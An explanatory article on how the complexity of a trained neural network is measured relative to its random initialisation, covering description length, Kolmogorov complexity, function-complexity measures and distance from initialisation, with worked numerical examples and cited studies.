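# Measuring the complexity of a trained neural network relative to its untrained initialisation

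## The two states of a network and the choice of reference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input such as a photograph or a chess position, passes it through several layers of multiplication and addition, and returns an output such as a label or a move. Before training, the weights are random. Training changes them in many small steps until the outputs become useful. Researchers measure how complex a network is in both states, usually to explain why trained networks work on inputs they were not trained on, and sometimes to shrink a network or estimate how much it has learned. By some measures a network grows more complex as it trains, while by others it grows simpler. Much of this disagreement comes from how each method treats the random initial weights.

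### From random numbers to trained weights

The initialisation is the set of random weights that a network has before training, or the distribution from which they come. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which samples each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero. The spread of that distribution matters because signals should neither grow nor fade as they pass through the layers. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025) gives the two standard formulas for the variance in a layer whose weights form an m × n matrix. Glorot initialisation uses 2/(m+n). He initialisation uses 2/n, which is twice as large for a square layer, to compensate for ReLU, an activation function that halves the signal's variance by setting negative values to zero. One line of code can specify either distribution for a layer of any size.

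Computers usually take these numbers from a pseudorandom generator rather than a physical source of chance. The generator expands a short number, the seed, into as long a stream as the program needs. JAX, a library for numerical computing, does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Anyone who has the seed and the same software can therefore reproduce every initial weight exactly. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used deep learning library, a seed gives the same stream of random numbers within the same environment, but identical results are not guaranteed across releases or processor types. A complete description of the initial weights must therefore specify the generator as well as the seed.

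Most networks are trained by a form of gradient descent, in which the program computes a loss, a number measuring how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released an unusually complete set of checkpoints for small language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed set both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Every run has 154 checkpoints, which start at step 0, the initialisation, get further apart up to step 512, and then follow every thousand steps to step 143,000. *PolyPythias* also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information from the internal values of each checkpoint, and compared their code length with a baseline from the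 untrained network at step 0.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards for its actions, without a set of correct answers. In the variant called self-play, the system produces its own data by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known case, AlphaZero, which starts from random weights. A tree search guided by the network picks the moves for both players. The rules determine whether the finished game is a win, draw or loss, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to predict that result and to match the search's move choices. The next games use the new weights.

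### Description length, Kolmogorov complexity and KL divergence

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a code on which sender and receiver have agreed. If they have agreed on a probability distribution, an outcome of probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one of eight equally likely outcomes costs three. An ill-fitting distribution costs more, and the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the excess. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, write it as

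KL(μ‖ν) = E_{x∼μ} [ log₂ ( μ(x) / ν(x) ) ],

which is the average number of extra bits per outcome when the outcomes follow μ and the code suits ν. Take a fair coin and a code built for a coin that lands heads three times in four. The excess is ½·log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½·log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits per toss. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is infinite when μ can produce something that ν rules out.

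Kolmogorov complexity does not require a probability distribution. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, with no limit on running time. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K in general, but the length of any program that outputs x and halts is an upper bound. Random strings almost never have a short program because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. Finzi and colleagues note that the share of n-bit strings that can be compressed by c bits or more is smaller than 2⁻ᶜ, which is less than one in a million for c = 20.

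A program that may read a second object, y, can sometimes produce x with far fewer instructions. The conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the smallest number of bits that such a program can have. K(trained | initial) is then the natural formal expression for what training has added to a network. A standard result, the chain rule, connects it with the unconditional quantity:

K(trained) ≤ K(initial) + K(trained | initial) + a logarithmic term.

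The consequences of the inequality depend on the source of the randomness in the initial weights. When the weights come from a seed, K(initial) is tiny, and conditioning on them makes almost no difference. If they came from physical noise, K(initial) would be enormous, and a network that had taken a single training step on a single example would have a huge K(trained) but a very small K(trained | initial).

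### Three things called "the network"

A network's complexity can mean that of its list of weights, of the function those weights compute, or of the learning system (the architecture, training code and initial weights together).

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that assigns to each list of weights the function that the network then implements. Many lists lead to the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the list but not the outputs. A layer of 1,000 distinct hidden units has 1,000! possible orders, so about 8,500 bits in a file of its weights record an order that has no effect on the function. That is a small part of the file, but it shows why a measure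 of the weights and a measure of the function can disagree.

The same learning system can also produce different functions from different seeds, even when they perform about equally well. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the ten seeds of a given size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

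It makes sense to ask how complex the weights are and how complex the function is. Compressibility mostly concerns the weights, and means how small the file can become before performance suffers. The learning system already has a short description, at least when its initial weights are generated from a seed. Generality has two meanings. For a function, it means performance on new inputs of the same kind, which the literature calls generalisation. For a learning system, it means the range of tasks the system can learn. AlphaZero illustrates the difference, because its generality belonged to the learning system and not to any trained network. Silver and colleagues used one architecture and one set of settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from a rescaling of the exploration noise, but they trained a separate instance for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi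 network cannot play Go well.

The word "compression" can refer to different objects. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of theory that had developed separately. One counts the bits in the weights, while the other, the information bottleneck, counts the bits that the internal representations keep about the input. Yang and colleagues proved a partial connection between them. When the part of the network that forms the representations is itself learned from the data, the bottleneck theory needs a correction term, which is never larger than the expected description length of the weights.

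### One million weights

A network of one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, takes up 32 million bits, or four megabytes. Blier and Ollivier use this case to show how wasteful the plain file is as a description. CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and a sender who knows nothing about the pictures can transmit all the labels in 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 166,000. Sending the weights of a network that predicts those labels would take about 200 times as many bits.

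Before training, the network has a far shorter description. If the layer sizes, the initialisation formula and the random number generator fit into a 2,000-byte program, and the seed has 64 bits, then 16,064 bits are enough to reproduce every weight exactly. This is about one two-thousandth of the size of the file.

After training, the description needs the same program and seed plus whatever specifies the change. A list of the new values would take 32 million bits, but instructions for rerunning the training are much shorter. If the receiver already has the CIFAR-10 images, the sender can add another 2,000 bytes of training code and the 166,000 bits of labels, and the receiver can train the network again from the seed. With the original program and seed, the total is about 198,000 bits, some 160 times less than the file. The rerun must match to the last digit, so PyTorch's caveat about versions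 and hardware applies here too. This total is only an upper bound, and a loose one when training has changed little of substance. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, consider a model with billions of weights after training on just a few data points. The model must be highly compressible because so little has gone into it, but its weights do not look compressible. They are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding them too coarsely changes the output.

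Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrasted the code that defines a network and its training with the trained network itself. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that hold knowledge about many kinds of object, and it may have no compact description. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the properties that result. They conjectured the same of brains, whose rules of development and learning may be simpler than the tuning and wiring those rules produce.

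In bits, the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The 100 lines do not yield the trained weights without the training images, and once the images count as given, the trained network does have a compact description, namely the rerun. That description is of no help to someone who wants to know how the network tells a cat from a dog, which was the point that Lillicrap and Kording cared about. A short program and an intelligible account are different things. (AlphaZero has no outside dataset to carry the difference, and Finzi and colleagues treat the source of the information in its weights as a puzzle.)

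### What the random start costs

All of these figures depend on what the receiver has before the message arrives. Three conventions for this are in use, and they give very different complexities for the same untrained network.

**The receiver already has the untrained network**, either as a seed or as the initial weights themselves. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the sender and receiver share the architecture, the exact initial weights, the optimiser with its settings, and the unlabelled data before any message is sent. Qiu and colleagues likewise let both sides agree on the initial model, the update rule and the seed. The untrained network then adds no bits to the message, so every bit is due to training. Strictly, someone has to supply the program and the seed, but Finzi and colleagues leave this out as a small constant. For the million-weight network the constant is 16,064 bits, which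 matters little beside a training change of 100,000 bits or more but would be far larger than a change of 1,000 bits.

**The initialisation can serve as a prior**, in which case the receiver knows the initialisation distribution but not the draw. Blier and Ollivier give the description length of the weights as KL(β‖α), where α is the agreed prior over weights and β is a distribution over weights the sender would accept transmitting. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) takes α to be the initialisation distribution and β to be uniform over a region around the network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. If the initialisation is uniform and its range contains the region, the description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the range's volume to the region's.

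Suppose each weight in the million-weight network can vary over a thousandth of its initial range without any visible effect. Specifying each weight then takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and specifying the whole network takes about 10 million. If half of the weights had no effect at all, they would need no bits and the total would be about 5 million. Only the precision that matters counts towards the total, because the sender can pick any point in the region and use that choice to carry part of another message. The receiver gets those bits back, which is why this is called the bits-back argument.

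Under this convention, the message length for an untrained network depends on what the receiver will accept. If any fresh draw will do, the receiver needs no message, since β equals α and the divergence is zero. If the receiver wants a network that behaves like one particular draw, the message must specify the region around that draw, just as for a trained network.

**The sender treats the initial weights as noise and transmits them in full.** The receiver knows neither the seed nor the distribution, so the weights count as a bare string of digits. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*. They regard random initial weights as highly complex and incompressible, and they divide a network's estimated complexity by that of a random object of the same length, so that a random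 network scores about 1 and a very regular one close to 0. The untrained million-weight network then takes up to 32 million bits to describe. The true figure is somewhat lower because the initial values cluster around zero, which makes some of the bits in each 32-bit number predictable.

The noise convention is in tension with the definition of Kolmogorov complexity (K), the quantity Bakhtiarifard and colleagues set out to estimate. The initial weights in their experiments look random, but if they came from a seeded generator, as is normal, their Kolmogorov complexity is only that of the program and seed. An estimator that examines small blocks of digits cannot detect this. For cryptographically secure generators, Finzi and colleagues show that the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the seed length plus a constant, while its entropy for any observer limited to polynomial running time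 is almost the full length of the output. Trying every 64-bit seed would take up to 2⁶⁴ runs, about 18 billion billion. The noise convention therefore describes the initial weights well as they appear to an observer with ordinary computing power and no seed, but it overestimates K by a factor of about two thousand in the example.

| Convention | What the receiver already has | Cost of the untrained million-weight network | Cost of the trained network |
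|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Program and seed | 0 bits (16,064 if the sender supplies them) | The change made by training |
| Prior | The initialisation distribution | 0 bits for any draw; 10 million for one particular draw, at the tolerance above | The same calculation for the region around the trained weights |
| Noise | Nothing | Up to 32 million bits | Up to 32 million bits, less any pattern that training has created |

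The choice of convention can determine in advance whether measured complexity rises or falls during training. If the convention assigns the untrained network zero complexity, training can only add to it. If it treats the initialisation as noise, the untrained network starts near the maximum and has little room to do anything but fall, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report a fall. Only a convention based on a prior allows either result, provided that one compares a particular untrained network with a particular trained one. Scherlis and Belrose expected the information content to rise during training, except possibly when a network consolidates its knowledge, and it did rise in their language models.

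A start without any randomness would disrupt this scheme. According to *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, no deterministic method that keeps the statistical properties of the Glorot and He formulas is in wide use. With such a method there would be no seed to send, and the free convention would work as before. The noise convention would depend on whether the compressor could detect the formula behind the weights. The prior would fail because a distribution with all its probability on a single point rules out every other list of weights. Encoding any network whose weights had changed from their initial values would then take infinitely many bits.

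## The function a network computes before and after training

Researchers can measure the complexity of a network's function from its inputs and outputs, without looking at the weights. The result doesn't depend on whether the random start counts as free, as a prior or as noise, because nobody has to send the weights. By most of these measures, an untrained network of a common design has low complexity, and training increases it. The activation function and the size of the initial weights can change that result.

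### Five measures

A simple function changes slowly as its input varies, while a complex one may go up and down many times. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, turned this into a number with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies. They evaluated networks with two inputs on a grid of 64 × 64 points and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength |f̃(k)| of each wave:

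C = Σ |f̃(k)|·‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|.

They also measured how well the outputs compress by rounding them to ten levels, running the list through Lempel–Ziv compression and counting the entries in the resulting dictionary. One version of the algorithm reads the list from left to right, repeatedly cutting off the shortest piece not yet in the dictionary and adding it. The count is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

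The average frequency and the dictionary are easy to work out for a function with one input, evaluated at eight points. If the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the waves of frequency 0 to 4 have strengths 4, 2.61, 0, 1.08 and 0, so the average frequency is (2.61 × 1 + 1.08 × 3) / 7.70, or about 0.76. The dictionary has five entries, which are 0, 00, 01, 1 and 11.

| Outputs | Average frequency | Dictionary entries |
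|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.76 | 5 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 4 |

The alternating list has by far the highest frequency but compresses about as well as the single step. Such cases are rare among the random networks that Teney and colleagues examined, where frequency and compressibility agreed closely.

The third measure, sensitivity, is the number of bits that must change in a string before a yes-or-no function of that string changes its answer. One can measure it by finding the nearest string with a different answer, or by flipping bits at random and counting the flips needed. The result depends on what the inputs are. If the eight outputs in the table belong to the strings 000 to 111 in order, the second list gives the first bit of each input and the third list gives the last. The two functions are then equally sensitive, although their frequencies differ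 by a factor of more than two.

Trajectory length comes from Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*. They moved the input along a curve, such as a circle, and measured the length of the path that a layer's values z(t) traced in response:

length = ∫ ‖dz/dt‖ dt.

In practice, one takes small steps along the curve and adds up the distances between successive values. A network that folds and stretches its input produces a long path.

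Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, defined geometric complexity as the average squared slope of the function at the data points:

GC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²,

where D is the dataset, the sum runs over its points, and the norm adds up the squares of all the partial derivatives. For a classifier, f gives the raw scores before the last step turns them into probabilities. The function f(x) = 3x has a geometric complexity of 9 on any dataset, and a constant function has zero. Doubling every score quadruples the geometric complexity even though the winning class stays the same. Trajectory length also grows with the scale of the outputs, whereas the Fourier average does not.

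### What untrained networks compute

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that wide random ReLU networks are insensitive to changes in their input. Their networks take n bits and classify them by the sign of a single output. For large n, the nearest string with a different classification is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in their simulations. For 784 bits, the number of pixels in a small image, the nearest change is on average at least about 4 flips away, and random flipping takes about 260. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible ones, the corresponding averages would be one and two.

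A short argument roughly explains the random-flip result. Over random draws of the weights, the outputs of a very wide network follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between two outputs depends only on how many bits their inputs share. If an output has variance Q, flipping one of the n input bits changes it by a random amount whose variance is at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes were independent, h flips would produce a change with variance 4Qh/n. This variance reaches Q, which is enough to reverse the output's sign, when h is about n/4. The full proof does not assume independence.

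Some simple functions are sensitive to small changes in their input. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones is odd, has a very short program, but flipping any bit changes the output, so a random network almost never computes it. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function used instead of ReLU, the distance to the nearest input with a different output grows with n in the same way, but it can shrink exponentially as layers are added.

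Ard Louis's group at Oxford had proposed this bias in 2018 on the basis of simulations. In later work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, asked how strong the bias has to be to help with learning. They used functions of seven bits, each of which is a list of 128 yes-or-no outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random networks and recorded which functions came up. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its Lempel–Ziv complexity K:

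P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2ᴷ, so there are vastly more complex functions to choose from. With tanh networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, most random networks computed complex functions. The bias had not gone away, since the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average one. It was just too weak to make up for their small number.

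The difference carried over to trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with small initial weights usually learned functions simpler than the target, and those with large initial weights usually learned functions more complex than it. The networks with large initial weights generalised much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Mingard and colleagues predicted the main trends from the untrained networks alone, by multiplying the probability of each level of complexity by how well functions at that level fit the training data. This suggests that the trends do not arise mainly because large initial weights make optimisation harder.

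Teney and colleagues extended the comparison to functions with continuous outputs and to many more architectures. Nearly all their random ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and variance, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Width had no effect.

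They found a similar pattern in untrained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave each copy one random token and had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. Across 1,000 copies, the sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the usual activation with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

Older results on trajectory length seem to suggest the opposite. Raghu and colleagues proved that the expected length of a curve passed through a random network grows exponentially with depth. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) likewise reports exponential growth when the initial weights are large enough to put the network in a chaotic regime. A network with a single hidden layer, whatever its weights, can lengthen a circle only in proportion to the square root of the layer's width.

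Curve length and the Fourier average conflict less than they seem to. For ReLU networks, Raghu and colleagues' lower bound multiplies the length at each layer by a factor proportional to the scale of the weights, so it implies growth only if the weights are large enough. Length can also increase without added bends, as when a network enlarges a circle tenfold. The Fourier average ignores such enlargement, which helps explain why it stays low for ReLU networks at any weight size. For tanh networks with large weights, there is no conflict because both measures indicate that the functions are complex.

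Scale also affects geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues tested untrained ReLU networks with 1 to 64 layers and found that deeper networks started closer to the constant zero function, and their geometric complexity also approached zero. Both initialisation formulas they used give the weights in a square layer half the variance of He initialisation, so the signal and the slopes shrink from layer to layer. Part of the low geometric complexity therefore comes from small outputs rather than a simple shape.

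### How training changes the function

Dherin and colleagues trained a ReLU network, with three layers of 300 neurons, to fit ten evenly spaced points on the parabola y = x² between −1 and 1. They measured its geometric complexity at steps 0, 10, 1,000 and 10,000, using five seeds. At step 0 the function was close to zero everywhere, and so was its geometric complexity. Both grew gradually, and by step 10,000 the curve nearly passed through all ten points. The parabola itself, with slope 2x, has a geometric complexity of about 1.63 at these points, which is a rough guide to how far the network's value had to rise. At each stage the curve seemed to be about as short as its training error allowed.

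Such a rise is almost unavoidable, because a constant function cannot fit data that vary. How far complexity rises depends on how the network is trained. When Dherin and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, every run fitted the training data, but higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower geometric complexity and better test accuracy. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the effect of batch size was unclear.

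Teney and colleagues found a similar rise in Fourier complexity when they trained small networks to reproduce a photograph from a ninth of its pixels. They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks fell back to their initial low complexity, so what they had learned depended on how the weights were arranged. Networks with tanh and similar activations kept some of the extra complexity, which means part of it came from the weights growing larger.

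Training can also make a function less sensitive to changes in inputs like the training data. De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using images of 784 black or white pixels. They measured the fewest pixel flips needed to change a network's answer. For random patterns of pixels, this was still about what theory predicts for an untrained network, 4.33 flips. It was more than 10 for correctly classified images and only 2.3 for misclassified test images. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Raghu's group, describes this as a trade-off between stability and expressivity. A single sensitivity figure for a trained network therefore means little unless the inputs it covers are stated.

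### Whether the starting complexity persists

Networks whose functions contain high frequencies at initialisation also tend to learn high frequencies better. In 2022 Ramasinghe and colleagues concluded that complexity at initialisation causes complexity in the trained network. Teney and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the architecture favours a certain level of complexity, both with random weights and in the solutions that gradient descent finds.

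To separate the two explanations, Teney and colleagues needed networks whose starting complexity did not match their architecture, so they trained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves and then fine-tuned them on lower-frequency ones. At first the fine-tuned networks kept some of the high frequencies, the tanh networks much more than the ReLU ones. With enough further training, this difference from the target disappeared in both. Teney and colleagues think the earlier experiments stopped too soon. Their results are preliminary and come from small networks with two inputs, but they are evidence against the idea that a complex starting point has a permanent effect.

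Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the number of passes through the data is a poor guide to how much training is enough. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every scale reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training set, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes left this gap almost unchanged. With Adam the gap was only 4.3 points. A standard well-tuned recipe, with a higher learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), removed it and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

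They explain this with a network of just two weights, a and b, whose output is a·b·x. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the final weights always retain some information about the initial ones. Larger steps, noise from small batches and weight decay all gradually erase that information. For plain gradient descent, Das and colleagues measure progress by the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. The 5,000-pass run had reached only about 0.012 by this measure. A run with a learning rate ten times higher and batches of 16 reached 4.7, and its gap was down to 9.7 points.

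These experiments tracked accuracy, not the complexity of the function. The networks also used batch normalisation, which largely cancels the scale of the weights, so they probably differed less in their initial functions than in how fast training could change those functions. The results do show that fine-tuning with a gentle training procedure may never be "enough", however long it runs.

The architecture's bias lasts longer, and it does not always help. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks to classify sums of integers by their remainder, a task where the answer changes often as the inputs vary. On the harder versions, the networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples, while some networks with other activations succeeded. A follow-up by Teney and others, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), used an automated search to find the best activation function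 for each task. For images, the best function was nearly identical to ReLU and its close relatives. For tabular data, regression and some arithmetic tasks, the best functions biased networks towards higher complexity.

### Estimating the average output without running the network

An untrained network is also simple in the sense that estimating its average output from its weights takes little computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The task is to estimate the mean output of a particular random network over normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

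The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n, and reducing the mean squared error to ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, for a total of n²/ε² operations. The method of Wu and colleagues needs about n/ε² when ε is small enough, which makes it faster by a factor of n. Their proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations. In their tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

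The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the values in each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values are from being normally distributed. The method keeps the cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest, which leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ.

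Dropping the remaining terms is safe because the weights are random. Each unit sums many values with unrelated weights, so its total is close to normally distributed, and any two units in a layer are only weakly correlated. Training selects weights that make units work together, so the dropped terms may then be large. The guarantee also holds only on average over random draws of the weights, and trained weights are not a typical draw.

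Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's weights were no longer random. For trained networks, they suggest splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part. They have not yet built a method for this, and it would probably require a record of the training run.

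### Same function, different weights

All of these measures depend only on the function a network computes, so they cannot distinguish between networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose all the weights and the bias leading into a hidden unit of a ReLU network are multiplied by ten, and the weights leading out of it are divided by ten. The weights are then far from their previous values, but the outputs stay exactly the same, and so do their frequency, compressibility, sensitivity and geometric complexity.

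Geometric complexity also does not reflect the amount of training. A network that has learned over a million steps to output zero has the same geometric complexity as one whose output was close to zero from the start. Telling them apart requires comparing each network's trained weights with its initial ones.

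## Distance from initialisation, and how it converts to bits

The simplest way to compare a trained network with its untrained state is to subtract one list of weights from the other and measure the length of the result. If W stands for the trained weights and W₀ for the initial ones, the distance from initialisation is

‖W − W₀‖ = √( Σ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)² ),

where the sum runs over all the weights in the network. It is zero before training. The norm ‖W‖ has the same formula with zeros in place of W₀, so it measures how far the weights are from the origin, the point at which every weight is zero.

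A network of one million weights, initialised with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a norm of about √(1,000,000 × 0.1²) = 100 before training. If training shifts each weight up or down by 0.01, its distance from initialisation is 10. If those shifts are unrelated to the initial values, the norm rises only to about 100.5, so almost all of it still comes from the random initialisation.

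### Measuring from the origin

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Generalization in Deep Networks* why the norm is a poor measure of what a network has learned. They calculated the product of the squared norms of all the layers in an untrained network. Earlier theorists had used this product to explain generalisation.

Suppose the network has d layers of weights and H units in each hidden layer. Under Glorot initialisation, each of the H² weights between two hidden layers has variance 1/H, so the squared norm of that layer is about H² × 1/H = H. There are d − 2 such layers. The squared norms of the first and last layers do not grow with H, because the number of inputs and outputs is fixed. The product of the squared norms therefore grows as H^(d−2). With five layers of weights, going from 100 to 1,000 units per hidden layer multiplies this product by 1,000.

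By this measure a wide untrained network is extremely complex, even though it has learned nothing from data and cannot have overfitted. Its weights do not depend on the training examples, so its error on m of them differs from its error on new ones only by sampling noise of about 1/√m, whatever the width. Distance from initialisation correctly gives this network a complexity of zero.

As H grows, random initialisations get further from the origin and from one another. Nagarajan and Kolter saw no reason to expect gradient descent to move the weights from there to near the origin. They proposed studying the set of weights that training reaches from a single initialisation on most datasets of a given size.

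They also considered the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's matrix can stretch a vector. It does not grow with width at initialisation, so the objection to the ordinary norm does not apply to it directly. But they proved that a network close to its initialisation must have a small product of spectral norms, which makes distance the more useful quantity to explain.

### How far training moves the weights

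Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They continued some of the MNIST runs until the correct digit scored at least 10 higher than any other digit on 99% of the images. As they increased the width, the distance from initialisation mostly stayed constant or fell. At very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the width. Nothing in the training procedure explicitly penalised distance, so gradient descent seems to keep it small by itself.

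The distance rose with the share of labels that were random, up to 100%, and it rose more steeply for larger training sets. A network has to memorise random labels one by one, which apparently requires larger changes to the weights. Some runs with random labels stopped when the loss was still about 10% of its initial value, while some runs with true labels reached about 1%, so their distances are not directly comparable.

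The distance also grew with the number of training examples m, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4. Ten times as much data therefore made the distance about 1.8 to 2.5 times as large.

A small distance would explain good generalisation only if networks near a given initialisation could not fit arbitrary data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a result of this kind for networks without activation functions. It concerns the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best network in a set can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. For linear networks within distance r of the initialisation, it is at most about

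d · cᵈ · (r + 1)ᵈ · max‖x‖ / √m,

where c is roughly constant and max‖x‖ is the length of the longest input. The width H does not appear.

The theorem leaves the important case, ReLU networks, unproved, since a linear network of any depth can compute only linear functions. It was meant to test whether the idea was worth pursuing, because if width had mattered even for linear networks, there would have been no hope for ReLU networks. The formula is also of little use for calculating actual guarantees. With r = 10 and d = 5, the factor (r + 1)ᵈ is about 161,000, and m would have to be about 26 billion for √m to cancel it.

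Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, filled part of the gap. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and most common activation functions, including ReLU. They measure distance unit by unit, multiplying the distance that each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved by the size of its outgoing weight:

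Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − w₀ⱼ‖.

A large movement adds little to this path norm if the unit barely affects the output. Earlier bounds used the product of the distance and the norm of the output layer, which can be much larger. The outgoing weights are measured from zero because their norm is usually close to their distance from initialisation. The resulting bound depends on the width only through its logarithm.

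Lei and Xie tested their bound on networks trained to distinguish ones from sevens in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and up to about 268 million weights. The bound stayed below 1, the largest possible value of the loss, at every width, while none of the earlier bounds they compared did so in all settings. However, the task is easy, and a bound just below 1 is a weak guarantee. Whether a similar bound would stay below 1 for deeper networks remains an open question.

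Even a proof for deep ReLU networks might not be enough. The results for linear and shallow networks rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and test error are close for every network in a set at once. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) constructs settings with more weights than examples in which every bound of this type is vacuous (it guarantees nothing).

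### From distance to bits

The description length in bits depends on both the distance and how precisely the receiver needs to know the weights. Suppose the receiver will accept weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on W, with standard deviation σ for each weight. Suppose also that both sides have W₀ and have agreed on a code suited to a normal distribution with the same σ, centred on W₀. The description length is then the KL divergence between the two distributions.

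For a single weight, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a value x is

[ (x − w₀)² − (x − w)² ] / (2σ²).

Over values drawn from the distribution centred on w, the average of (x − w)² is σ² and the average of (x − w₀)² is σ² + (w − w₀)². The σ² terms cancel. Adding up the remaining terms for all the weights gives

KL = ‖W − W₀‖² / (2σ²) nats.

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

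For the network with a distance of 10, σ = 0.1 gives 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. If the code is centred on the origin instead, a norm of 100 gives 500,000 nats, or about 721,000 bits. The untrained network would also need about 721,000 bits, so nearly all of these bits encode the random initial weights.

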